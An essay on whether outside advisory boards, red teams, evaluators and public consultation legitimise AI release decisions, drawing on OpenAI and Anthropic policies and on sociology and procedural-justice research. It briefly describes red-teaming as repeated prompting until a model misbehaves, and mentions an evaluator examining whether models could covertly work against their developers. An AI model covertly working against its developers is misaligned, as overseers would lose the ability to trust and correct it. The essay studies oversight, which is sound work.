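# Whether external advisory boards and red teams legitimise AI release decisions

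## Who is consulted before an AI release, and what legitimacy means

A company that has trained an AI model has to decide whether to make it available, to whom, and with what restrictions. This is called the release decision, and the term also covers launching a new feature in an existing product. The company makes the decision itself, mostly on evidence gathered by its own staff. When it announces the release, it often also mentions outsiders, such as academics who gave advice or testers who tried to make the model misbehave.

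OpenAI's 2025 parental controls for ChatGPT are a small example. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of a new advisory group, describes how the company asked individual members which controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in distress. Their answers shaped the tone of the messages. OpenAI added that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." It did not say in the announcement whether it had asked the experts if it should launch the controls at all, or what, if anything, they had advised against.

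The consultation might give that parent a good reason to accept the controls as OpenAI built them, or it might only make her feel better about them. Or the experts may have lent their names to something OpenAI was going to do anyway.

### Two senses of legitimacy

Those possibilities are called normative legitimacy, perceived legitimacy and ratification. A decision has normative legitimacy if the people it affects have good reason to accept it, even if they disagree with it. The parent, for example, may have wanted stricter controls and still grant that OpenAI decided properly. A decision has perceived legitimacy if people believe that the company decided properly and that they should accept the result. Surveys and experiments can measure perceived legitimacy, but they can't establish normative legitimacy, which requires an argument about what counts as a good reason. Ratification is consultation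 that lends approval to a decision it had no real chance of changing.

The definition of ratification does not depend on motive, so it covers a company that sincerely asks for advice too late to use it. Agreement does not prove that advisers merely ratified a plan, since they may have been able to change it but found nothing to change.

When AI companies explain why they bring in outsiders, they often talk about how others will see the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for models that could cause severe harm, covers outside testing under the heading "Building trust". The stated aim is for the public, governments and other companies to trust OpenAI to keep to its policy. In its equivalent rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it wants outside reviewers' judgments to "carry significant weight in the eyes of the public". This is a reasonable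 aim, but the weight the public gives a judgment may not match the weight it deserves.

Legitimacy also differs from safety, legality and trust, as an invented case illustrates. Suppose a chief executive hears that a rival will launch a homework tutor on Friday. She releases her own company's tutor on Thursday, before the safety team has finished its tests, without consulting anybody, and afterwards refuses to explain. The tutor turns out to be harmless, so the release was safe. If no law required the tests, it was also legal. Customers who like the company's other products may trust it, and might well call the launch proper in a poll. But nobody had good reason to accept the decision on Thursday, because nobody, including the chief executive, knew that the tutor was harmless.

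Safety matters to legitimacy, but a safe outcome alone does not make a release decision legitimate. A procedure that regularly catches dangerous models gives people a reason, probably a strong one, to accept its results. That reason comes from how the procedure works and from its record, so it does not apply to the executive, who had no procedure. Conversely, a company can test honestly, listen to its critics, and still release a model with a fault that everyone missed.

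### Five ways of bringing outsiders in

Companies use five main arrangements. The table gives their usual terms, which particular agreements vary.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the participants | What they see | What the company asks of them | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board: a standing group of outsiders who give advice | The company | Whatever the company brings to them | Opinions on policies or on products in preparation | No; the company may reject the advice |
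| Red team: people who try to provoke harmful or unsafe behaviour | Usually the company | The model's responses to their attempts | Failures, with the method that produced them | No; they hand over findings |
| Third-party evaluator: an outside organisation that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims | Usually the company, by agreement with the organisation | The model, and sometimes the developer's own evidence | A measurement or a judgment on a claim | No; they report |
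| Embedded evaluator: a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside the company | As above | Internal systems, data and staff | An investigation of how the company trains, tests or monitors its models | No; they report, with more to go on |
| Public consultation: an exercise that asks members of the public or interested groups for their views | The company sets the rules for taking part | Background material and a question | Preferences and values | No |

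Red-teaming can prove that an AI model has a weakness, but not that it has none. The name comes from military war games, by way of cybersecurity, where a red team plays the attacker. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the method for AI, drawing on a December 2024 workshop. Testers learn what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy, until it does it or they give up. CSET warned against treating the results as more than "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". The developer's guesses about what might go wrong also determine who sits on the team and which scenarios they try, so even outside testers may not test for a harm that nobody at the company thought of. Workshop participants agreed that the field had no settled best practice.

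A third-party evaluator is an organisation with its own methods and a reputation to protect, which should make it harder to steer, but the developer still has a large say in the assignment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to. One principle gives the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. That is sensible where a finding would help an attacker, but it also means that the public hears of a problem later than the company does.

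Embedded evaluation is new. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can use some of the material OpenAI's own researchers use: source code, training data, monitoring systems, versions of models saved partway through training, and conversations with engineers. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In September, Altman undertook to match Anthropic's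 pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee.

Public consultation is useful for questions such as whether a chatbot should discuss suicide with a sixteen-year-old, where a machine-learning engineer has no obvious claim to know better than a member of the public. It is unlikely to reveal that a model can help design a pathogen.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another. The framework covers three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and only severe harm, so it doesn't apply to decisions about parental controls, for example. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people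 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

For a model that does, OpenAI staff first run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders. They judge whether the model has reached a "High" level, meaning that it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, or a "Critical" one, meaning that it opens a new route to such harm. They can also ask for deeper study first. A model that has reached High also needs a Safeguards Report, which covers the protections planned for the release and how well they work. The Advisory Group can then recommend release, request more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, so executives can overrule the people who have studied the evidence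 most closely. The Safety and Security Committee of the board of directors oversees these decisions.

OpenAI may involve outsiders at several points in this sequence, but only under certain conditions. If it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, it will have third parties evaluate the model's capabilities "when available and feasible". It will have them stress-test the safeguards if it sees a need and good testers are available. The Advisory Group "may opt" to hear independent experts, whose opinions become part of the evidence it considers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later to meet Californian and European rules, is no firmer, providing that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". Under these two documents, OpenAI could release a model without consulting any outsiders.

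OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that internal evaluations, "in addition to expert assessments", had led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Those experts could have been employees or outsiders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the designation, the company's first at that level, and discussed the stronger safeguards the model required. The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that rule, and it also judged when a model fell under it and what would satisfy it. Those judgments may all have been right, but OpenAI was judging its own case, and outside consultation would have to supply an independent judgment.

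### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised it several times since, with version 3.4 taking effect on 8 July. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. The current text instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones determine how fast the industry moves.

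The main document is now the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Staff experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Anthropic "will usually also seek feedback from trusted external parties". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans that depend on it.

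The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the directors, receive the report and the decision only after this. The one exception is when the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that Anthropic adds little to risks that other companies' models create anyway, in which case the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

Formal review by outsiders is a separate process, which Anthropic describes as an experiment. Anthropic must commission a review if the report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Otherwise, review is optional unless the Trust asks for it. According to Anthropic's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the Trust gained this power in April, in version 3.2, along with the power to approve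 the choice of reviewers.

Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers also may not be close friends or relatives of anyone there, which here means family, romantic partners or housemates. The company should avoid organisations that depend entirely on work from AI developers. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and may publish their disagreements, as long as they leave out confidential details.

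The outside reviewers' weak point is that their comments will tend to arrive after the decision they concern. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days, but the executives have normally approved the report by then. The comments could still shape the next decision, and an executive who expects published criticism may decide more carefully. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust begin theirs.

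So outside reviewers and testers have no veto at either company. Anthropic, however, writes in the same policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and determine whether their safety arguments are adequate.

### Whether a board's decisions should bind

A company could give outsiders that kind of power over its own releases by contract. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices in designing an ethics board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. The paper defines an ethics board as any collective body intended to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation, so it covers boards made up of employees as well as advisory boards of outsiders.

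A board inside the company gets information more easily, but management can dissolve it, and its decisions are very hard to make legally binding. A board that is a separate legal entity can sign a contract requiring the company to follow its decisions but, as Schuett and colleagues point out, it cannot force the company to comply. If the company releases the model anyway, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, which a company expecting large profits from a launch might accept. The contract can also let the company's directors override the board under set conditions, for instance by a majority as large as the board's own.

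A board without legal power can still put pressure on the company. It can publish its advice in the hope of a public outcry, or its members can resign. Employees may also threaten to leave, which matters if the company struggles to replace them. These pressures work only if someone outside the boardroom learns what the board advised.

Schuett and colleagues think that binding boards would probably be more effective and a more credible commitment, but they expect many companies to oppose them, mainly because they would undermine the companies' own power. When they wrote, the only board they could find with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which decides whether particular content may stay on Facebook and Instagram, not whether to release a model.

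Less dramatic choices about the board's design matter too. If the company appoints every new member, it can shift the board's outlook over time, so the paper favours letting the board fill its own vacancies and protecting members from removal over the substance of their decisions. Too high a voting threshold makes it hard for the board to act. Part-time members may not have time to examine a complex model. A board can even do harm if other teams assess risks less thoroughly because they assume the board will catch what they miss.

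The paper's standard for a board is how much it reduces risk, which is not quite the same as legitimacy. A board of experts picked by the company, whose decisions are binding, might make releases much safer and still leave the people affected with no say in who judges for them or by what values.

A board with a binding vote may still only ratify the company's decision. Members who can veto a release have little real chance of changing anything if they first learn of the model just before launch, from a summary the company wrote. An advisory group has a good chance of changing the outcome if executives nearly always act on its objections, whatever its charter says about who makes the final decision.

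## Theory: how consultation could justify a decision or merely ratify it

Influence alone does not make a decision legitimate. If a company let its biggest customer choose a model's release date, nobody else would have any more reason to accept the date. People who think consultation can legitimise a decision have to explain why outsiders' participation gives others a reason to accept it. They appeal to what a company owes the people it puts at risk, to what outsiders know, or to the value of making powerful people explain themselves. Each argument calls for different outsiders, so a consultation can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

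### Giving affected people a say

1. People should have a say in decisions that put their important interests at risk.
2. The release of an AI model can put many people's important interests at risk, including people who never use it.
3. Consultation gives those people a say.

If all three claims hold, people have a better reason to accept a release that followed a consultation than one that did not.

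The claim that people should have a say in decisions that affect them is too broad. A baker who opens a shop opposite another bakery may ruin its owner, but few people think he should have asked the owner first. The claim is much more plausible when people can't avoid the risk by turning down the product. A parent can keep a chatbot off her son's phone, but a hospital can't opt out of an attack by somebody who used a model to find a security flaw in its network. So the argument applies mainly to models with dangerous capabilities, and hardly at all to changes such as a new voice for an assistant.

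Even then, the company may not be the right body to give people a say. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call to involve more people, more directly, in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. The first of his five objections is that the call rests on weak grounds, and he would rely on existing political institutions instead. Voters already have some say over AI through the legislature they elect. On that view, a company that convenes forty members of the public spends money to give only those forty a second say.

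This objection is strongest where the legislature has actually made rules about releases. Where it hasn't, voters have had no earlier say. A legislature that leaves releases to companies may have made a choice too, but legislatures are slow, and it is hard to tell a choice from a delay. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, list eight arguments against democratising AI that they consider plausible at first glance but mistaken. They allow that democratisation may have drawbacks, and conclude only that people should be careful about dismissing it too early. Their conclusion leaves room for the demand for a say, but does not show that a company's own consultation would meet it.

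It is hard to see how consulting a panel could give a company the public's consent to a release, because the panel has only a handful of members and the release may put millions of people at risk. If a landlord wants to remove a fire escape, and he picks three of his forty-three tenants, explains the plan and gets their agreement, those three have accepted the risk for themselves. The other forty never gave them the authority to accept it for anybody else. A company's panel cannot consent for the public for the same reason.

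Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, made a related complaint about American programmes for poor neighbourhoods. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation to one of them, Model Cities. She wrote that officials would put a few hand-picked poor people on a public board. If those members answered to no constituency and the old elite kept most of the seats, the elite could easily outvote them.

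A company could choose its panel at random from the people its model affects. It would lose the power to pick agreeable members, and the panel would give it some idea of what the others might say once they had heard the release plan. Random selection still wouldn't give the members any authority. An election would, but the people who bear the risks of an AI model live all over the world, many of them don't use it, and nobody has a list of them.

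Defenders of consultation can instead make a weaker claim, that a company owes the people it puts at risk a hearing and an answer, and that a panel can help it provide both. A panel can't waive other people's objections, but it can state them, just as one tenant can point out that the third floor has no other exit. The landlord case doesn't refute the weaker claim, but a company that relies on it can't then present its panel's approval as the public's.

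### What outsiders know

Expert panels and red teams don't represent anybody, so the case for them has to rest on what they know about a release that the company does not. If the company asks them and acts on the answers, it will make fewer mistakes, and a more reliable procedure gives people a better reason to accept its results.

In Arnstein's example from Denver, planners in the Model Cities programme thought that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed lessons in how to spend their money. The residents explained that the shopkeepers did overcharge, but also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners and the residents then agreed to drop the lessons and set up credit institutions instead. The residents could change the plan without a veto because they knew why people used the shops, which the planners hadn't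 understood.

AI developers have blind spots of the same kind. *Democratising AI*, a GovAI paper, gives as one reason for wide release that developers learn how people use and misuse a tool in more situations than they could test, or even imagine, beforehand. This supports the claim that outsiders know more, but it also weakens the case for a panel, because twenty advisers can't anticipate what a million users will do. A company might learn more by releasing the product in stages and watching. It probably would with a homework tutor that makes mistakes in algebra. But if a model might help somebody attack a power grid, waiting to learn from the first misuse is too dangerous, so the company has to ask people beforehand even though they will miss things.

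A company also learns little from consultation if the people it asks don't know their options. Surveys in poor American neighbourhoods kept finding that mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein pointed out that most of these women didn't know what else was possible, and assumed they had the best chance of getting something small. If they had known that free health insurance was an option, they might have ranked playgrounds lower.

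Even if a company consults well and its advisers tell it what they think, the public hears only that a panel looked at the model and was satisfied, and it hears this from the company that chose the panel and wrote the announcement. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how the company obtained the panel's approval.

### An illustration: what a panel's approval is worth

The figures in this example are invented. People initially think a release has an 80% chance of being safe. A panel then reviews the release and either clears it or objects. It objects to 70% of unsafe releases and 10% of safe ones, so it is useful but far from perfect.

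Out of 100 such releases, 80 are safe and 20 are unsafe. The panel clears 72 of the safe ones and 6 of the unsafe ones. Of the 78 releases it clears, 72 are safe, so a clearance raises the probability of safety from 80% to about 92%:

P(safe, given a clearance) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72 / 0.78 ≈ 0.92

If the panel objects, the probability falls to about 36%, because only 8 of the 22 releases that it objects to are safe.

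Now suppose that the company asks three equally good panels, whose errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. The company publishes one clearance if it gets any, and doesn't mention the other results. A safe release nearly always gets at least one clearance (1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%), but an unsafe release also gets one about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%), because it goes without one only if all three panels object. Somebody who sees the clearance and knows that the company works this way should put the chance of safety at about 86%, while somebody who doesn't know will still put it at 92% and underestimate the chance that the release is unsafe by nearly half.

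| What the company does | Safe releases with a published clearance (out of 80) | Unsafe releases with a published clearance (out of 20) | Chance that such a release is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks one panel and publishes its verdict | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| Asks three panels and publishes one clearance if it gets any | 80 | 13 | 86% |
| Asks ten panels and publishes one clearance if it gets any | 80 | 19 | 80% |
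| Asks a panel that always clears | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Asks three panels and publishes every verdict, and all three clear | 58 | Fewer than 1 | 99% |

With ten panels, the published clearance provides almost no evidence that the release is safe, even though every panel did its work honestly. A company can also make a single panel's clearance uninformative by appointing lenient members. If the panel objects to only 30% of unsafe releases and 2% of safe ones, its clearance raises the probability that a release is safe to just 85%.

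Asking several panels is a good idea if the company publishes every verdict. Three clearances would raise the probability to 99%. One clearance and two objections would lower it to about 20%, but a reader who saw only the clearance would think it had risen. So a company that wants people to rely on its panels should announce beforehand whom it will ask and publish all their verdicts.

The assumption of independent errors is optimistic, because panels that work from the same company summary will tend to miss the same things. If they always made identical mistakes, the company could gain nothing by picking among their verdicts, but three clearances would be no stronger evidence than one.

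In this example, a panel with no power over releases can still inform the public, because its clearance is evidence of safety even if the company would have released the model anyway. It can't protect the public, though, because all 20 unsafe releases go out if the company ignores it. If the company instead drops everything the panel objects to, only 6 unsafe releases go out, but 8 safe ones are also dropped.

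### Making the company answer for its decision

Outside scrutiny might matter even if the outsiders know nothing that the company doesn't, just as an auditor need not understand a business better than its managers do. On this argument, people who impose risks on others should have to give their reasons to somebody who can question them and cause trouble if the reasons are bad. A company that decides alone, on evidence only it has seen, doesn't have to do that, but if it lets outsiders examine the evidence and object in public, it has answered for its decision and given everyone else a reason to take the decision more seriously.

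But a company usually picks the reviewers it is supposed to answer to. It may also pay them, control what they see and have final say over what they publish. Reviewers who want another contract have a reason to soften their criticism. They then answer to the company, although the argument depends on the company answering to them.

Defenders of external review can reply that if reviewers publish what they find, journalists, customers, courts and legislators can impose consequences, and the company doesn't appoint any of them. This is a good reply if the reviewers may publish freely. If their contract forbids it, only the company hears their findings, and the public is no better placed to hold anybody to account.

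The reply also holds only if somebody reads what the reviewers publish and acts on it. Sociologists who study organisations have found reasons to doubt that this happens.

### Procedures that exist to reassure

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their offices and procedures because they are expected to, whether or not these help with the work. One of their examples is econometric analysis, the statistical modelling of economic data, which can help to justify a plan to investors and customers even if nobody has read, understood or believed it. If the plan fails, the managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. A chief executive could use an expert panel in both ways, to justify a release at launch and to show prudence if it goes badly.

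Procedures adopted for appearance often get in the way of the work, so organisations separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. An office has staff and holds meetings, but the rest of the organisation carries on much as before. These organisations also try to minimise inspection, because an inspector might notice the gap. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies tend to accept credentials and broad assurances at face value anyway.

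People inside these organisations need not be cynical for this to happen. They assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly and often work hard to make that true. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent", and they take no position on whether such organisations are less effective overall.

If this theory is right, AI companies will set up advisory councils when rivals, officials or journalists begin to expect them. The councils will look alike on paper, but companies will differ a good deal in whether anyone uses the advice. This should happen most where customers can't judge the product for themselves. Anyone who reads French can judge a chatbot's French, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether the chatbot would help someone build a weapon, so the company has to offer a reassuring procedure for that risk. It would count against the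 theory if companies scrapped councils that did not improve their decisions, kept useful ones that the public had never heard of, or invited inspectors who could embarrass them.

Meyer and Rowan suggested an experiment to test whether banks lend more to firms whose plans come with econometric projections. A positive result would show that the projections reassure banks, but not that the projections are useless, because a procedure can reassure people and also work.

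To tell whether consultation justified a decision or merely ratified it, one has to look at what the organisation does with the advice. In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, Boswell tries to explain why governments keep commissioning research and then ignoring it. The usual explanations cover only why the research has no effect: politicians worry about elections, officials lack the time or skill to use it, and researchers write about the wrong things. They don't explain why officials keep ordering more. Boswell argues that officials value the research for other reasons. It can make an organisation look competent, which she calls a legitimising use, or support a position in a dispute, which she calls a substantiating use. In an instrumental use, by contrast, the organisation wants the content of the research to do its work better.

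Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, earlier set out how an observer could distinguish these uses. An organisation that wants research for its content picks topics that match its targets, has decision-makers who follow the findings closely, and doesn't much care who knows about the research. An organisation that wants to look competent has looser links between researchers and decision-makers, and publicises the research widely. An organisation in a dispute picks topics its opponents are arguing about and publicises whatever helps its side.

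An AI company's publicity about its advisers is hard to interpret. On Boswell's list, a company that talks a lot about its advisers appears to be seeking legitimacy. But a company can't answer to the public in secret either, so it matters which facts it publishes. Naming eminent advisers shows that a consultation took place, but publishing their advice, including what the company rejected, gives readers evidence they can use to criticise the company.

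Boswell also expects organisations to use expert knowledge differently depending on what earns them support. Those that depend on their results will want knowledge for its content, while those that depend on what they say and decide will want to be seen to have it. An AI company is a bit of both, since customers soon find out whether its product works but have to take its word about severe risks. Boswell expects organisations to use experts against their opponents mainly when both sides agree that evidence should settle the matter. A company would therefore cite scientists more readily in an argument about bioweapons than in one about whether teenagers should confide in a chatbot.

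Her own case was the European Commission's work on immigration. She wrote that she chose a department and subject where symbolic uses were especially likely, so the case can show that they are possible but not that they are common. The theory would be a poor fit for an AI company whose executives quietly asked for advice on matters they were unsure about and then changed their plans.

### What happens to the people who take part

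In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the American sociologist Philip Selznick studied how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and ran farm programmes in the American South, dealt with possible opponents. He used the term co-optation for bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to it. The agency did this in two ways. It gave established farming interests real influence, mostly without publicising it. It also gave ordinary farmers a visible part in its programmes through local associations, which made them share responsibility for the programmes but gave them little power.

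The agency Selznick studied co-opted farming interests, and they changed its policies, which people who use "co-optation" as an insult tend to forget. On Selznick's account, outsiders get influence if they could have hurt the organisation from outside, and otherwise they get only a formal role. An AI company that behaved this way would put respected academics on a public council and listen privately to governments and large customers. If outsiders who could not hurt the company regularly changed its releases, that would be evidence against his account. A critic who goes quiet after joining a council has not necessarily been co-opted, because she may have seen evidence that answered her criticisms.

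Arnstein's ladder ranks arrangements by how much power the affected people have. She did not count the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, as participation. The next three rungs are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism, and the top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. A company's advisory board would reach placation at best, because its members may advise as much as they like, but the company judges whether the advice is feasible.

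What she calls manipulation is the closest to ratification. In her example, officials ask a neighbourhood council to sign a proposal for a centre that is supposed to bring doctors, welfare workers and job specialists under one roof. They don't mention that the centre will only refer people to the same queues at the same agencies across town. The council has no technical adviser of its own, and its members realise only after the opening ceremony which questions they should have asked.

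Arnstein defined participation as power, so her low opinion of consultation follows partly from her definition. She also called the ladder a simplification and meant it to be provocative. If she is right, advice without power should leave plans mostly unchanged. Her own article includes a counterexample, Denver, and many similar cases would seriously weaken her argument. She was writing about poor people whom officials had shut out of decisions, which does not describe a professor of psychiatry on a company's council. The ladder can be used to rank how much say such a council gives the public, but not its members' expertise.

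A consultation can also produce acceptance without giving anybody what they wanted. Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist, explained in *Legitimation durch Verfahren* ("Legitimation through Procedure", 1969) how courts, elections and legislatures get people to accept decisions that go against them. People take part because nobody knows the result in advance. They accept a role, such as plaintiff, and keep to the arguments it allows, which gradually narrows a broad grievance to a specific one. By the time they lose, they have treated the procedure as binding, and though they may stay angry, other people see little reason to join their protest.

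Luhmann's theory concerns perceived legitimacy, which depends on the outcome looking open. Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven where it did not. Residents demanded to know why they had played no part in drawing up a proposal for federal money. The director said the proposal only requested planning funds and that they would be deeply involved later. He and a colleague ran the meeting by themselves and called for a show of hands on each item, asking, for instance, who was in favour of a health clinic. The residents had seen this before and went on to demand control of the programme.

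It would count against Luhmann's theory if people readily accepted the results of procedures they knew to be empty, or if participants who lost protested harder than people who had not taken part. Experiments on the voice effect address part of this. In any case, consultation should do less to win acceptance for an AI company's decisions than for a court's, because the company's consultation binds nobody and a participant who loses can go straight to a newspaper.

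In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues distinguished between participation in machine learning as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label training data participate through their work. Consultation briefly collects people's views for a particular project. Participation as justice requires lasting relationships in which the people affected have some power. The paper uses the term "participation-washing" for presenting work or short consultations as though they gave people a share in power.

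A red-teamer who spends a weekend trying to break a model does useful work for the company, which is a reason to pay her. Her findings are evidence about the model, but she has no say in whether the company releases it. If Sloane and colleagues are right, companies will blur the difference between helping to test a model and having a say in its release, and will keep most of the benefit. A company would be a counterexample if it paid and credited the people who helped it, stayed in touch with them after the launch, and dropped a project because they opposed it.

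### Six tests of influence

These writers disagree about why consultation turns into ratification, but their cases go wrong at similar points. Six questions cover those points, and they apply to a red team or an evaluator as well as to a board:

1. Timing: did the company seek advice while the decision was still open?
2. Scope: could the body say no, or only advise on how to go ahead?
3. Information: did it see the relevant evidence?
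4. Independence: who chose it, and who paid it?
5. Publication: did its advice become public?
6. Response: did the company answer, and did anything change?

Consulting people after the company has made a decision can only ratify it, by definition, because they can no longer influence it. Arnstein noted that people have little chance to change a plan if officials inform them at a late stage. The formal decision may come very late, so it also matters what the company had committed itself to before it consulted anyone. An executive who has announced a launch date and signed up customers can still cancel, but doing so will be much harder than it would have been two months earlier.

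The consultation in New Haven was narrow in scope. Residents could vote for or against a clinic, but not on whether officials should have written the proposal without them. Residents in Denver could tell the planners that the whole programme was a mistake. Advice on how to do something can still be valuable, particularly when experts help to design a safeguard, but it does not support the decision to go ahead. A company that asked experts only about the design should not cite them as having approved the launch.

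Both the council that signed for the neighbourhood centre and the mothers who asked for playgrounds lacked information. For an AI model, the relevant evidence includes unfavourable test results and the safeguards the company plans to use. A panel that sees only a summary may reach the wrong conclusion even if its members are honest and clever.

Independence matters to all three arguments for consultation. The tenants the landlord consulted could not speak for the others, partly because he had picked them. Approval from a lenient panel is weaker evidence of safety than approval from a strict one, and reviewers who hope for more work may not press hard. Payment alone is a weak sign of trouble, because people should be paid for skilled work, and a company that used only volunteers would mostly hear from those who could afford to work unpaid. The company's ability to end the arrangement when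 it dislikes the advice is a stronger sign.

The main reason publication matters is that readers can't interpret a clearance unless they know about the objections, as the illustration with three panels shows. A company that withholds findings because they would help an attacker can still say how many bodies it consulted, broadly what each concluded, and whether it left anything out.

A company's response to advice is the most direct evidence of the advice's influence, but it is easy to misread. The company may have already been about to make the change its advisers recommended, or it may have kept its plan because they found nothing wrong with it. Written reasons for the decision help to distinguish these cases, especially if the company records its own view before it hears the advice.

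A body that passes all six tests has had a real chance to influence the decision. Passing doesn't make its advice good or give it any right to speak for the public, since even a customer who picks the release date might pass most of the tests.

A long record is more informative than a single case. The panel in the illustration objects to 22 releases in 100, so it clears any one release 78% of the time, and a single clearance is little evidence that it is a rubber stamp. It would clear ten in a row only about 8% of the time, and twenty in a row less than 1%. If a company's advisers had approved twenty releases without an objection, the products might be unusually safe or the advisers unusually agreeable, and outsiders would need to read the advice to find out which.

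## Experiments: whether consultation makes people accept a decision

Red-teamers might accept an AI release more readily because they could tell the company what they found and what they think of the model. Other people affected by the release might also accept it more readily because red-teamers had a say, though most of them learn, at most, that the company consulted someone. Psychologists have studied how having a say affects the people consulted since the 1970s, mostly in laboratories. More recently, political scientists have used surveys to study people who were not consulted themselves.

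An AI company's council might have ten members, while its chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. A claim that consultation has made a release acceptable to the public is therefore nearly always about people who were not consulted, and finding that the ten members were content would not support it.

Both lines of research measure perceived legitimacy, which includes both whether people think the company's procedure was fair and whether they accept its decision. Somebody may think the procedure was fair and still reject the decision. The two attitudes usually go together in surveys, but consultation affects them differently. Researchers also have to allow for outcome favourability, which is how closely a decision matches a person's preference, because people tend to judge any procedure generously when they get the decision they wanted.

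### People who get to speak

The voice effect is the finding that people judge a procedure fairer when they can state their view. They might like speaking because it improves their chances of getting what they want, or for its own sake, because a decision-maker who listens treats them as someone whose opinion counts. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to study people who speak when it can no longer affect the decision.

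*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) reports an experiment in which 179 students worked towards a goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke.

The students who spoke afterwards could not influence the goal, which had already been set. They still thought the procedure fairer than the silent students did, so people value a hearing even when it can't help them. But they thought it less fair than did the students who spoke before the goal was set, so influence, or at least the hope of it, matters too. The researchers also measured how much control the students felt they had, which accounted for some but not all of the effect of speaking on perceived fairness.

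This result makes it hard to use participants' satisfaction as evidence that a company listened. The late hearing could not change the goal, but it still made people feel better about the procedure. If a company fixed its launch plans and then invited testers to comment, the testers might well think it had treated them fairly. A survey would then show a benefit from consulting them, even though their comments had not changed the launch.

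The study is limited because students given a target for a short task have little at stake and don't return later to see whether anyone took their advice.

Folger and colleagues (1979), in *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity*, found that letting people speak before a decision can backfire. They studied people who received an unfair outcome, some of whom had been able to speak first. Speaking could make the outcome easier to accept. But people who had spoken to no effect, and then learned that a peer also thought the outcome unfair, could end up more dissatisfied than people who had never had a say. Psychologists call this the frustration effect. One explanation is that people who have spoken in vain begin to suspect the invitation was a sham, and a peer's agreement makes it harder for them to suppose they were simply wrong.

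The effect of having a say also depends on whether people expect one. Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke (1996), in *The Consistency Rule and the Voice Effect*, told some participants in advance that they would get a say and others that they would not. Among people who expected a say, those who didn't get one judged the procedure less fair than those who did. Having a say usually makes a procedure seem fairer, but it did not for people who expected none.

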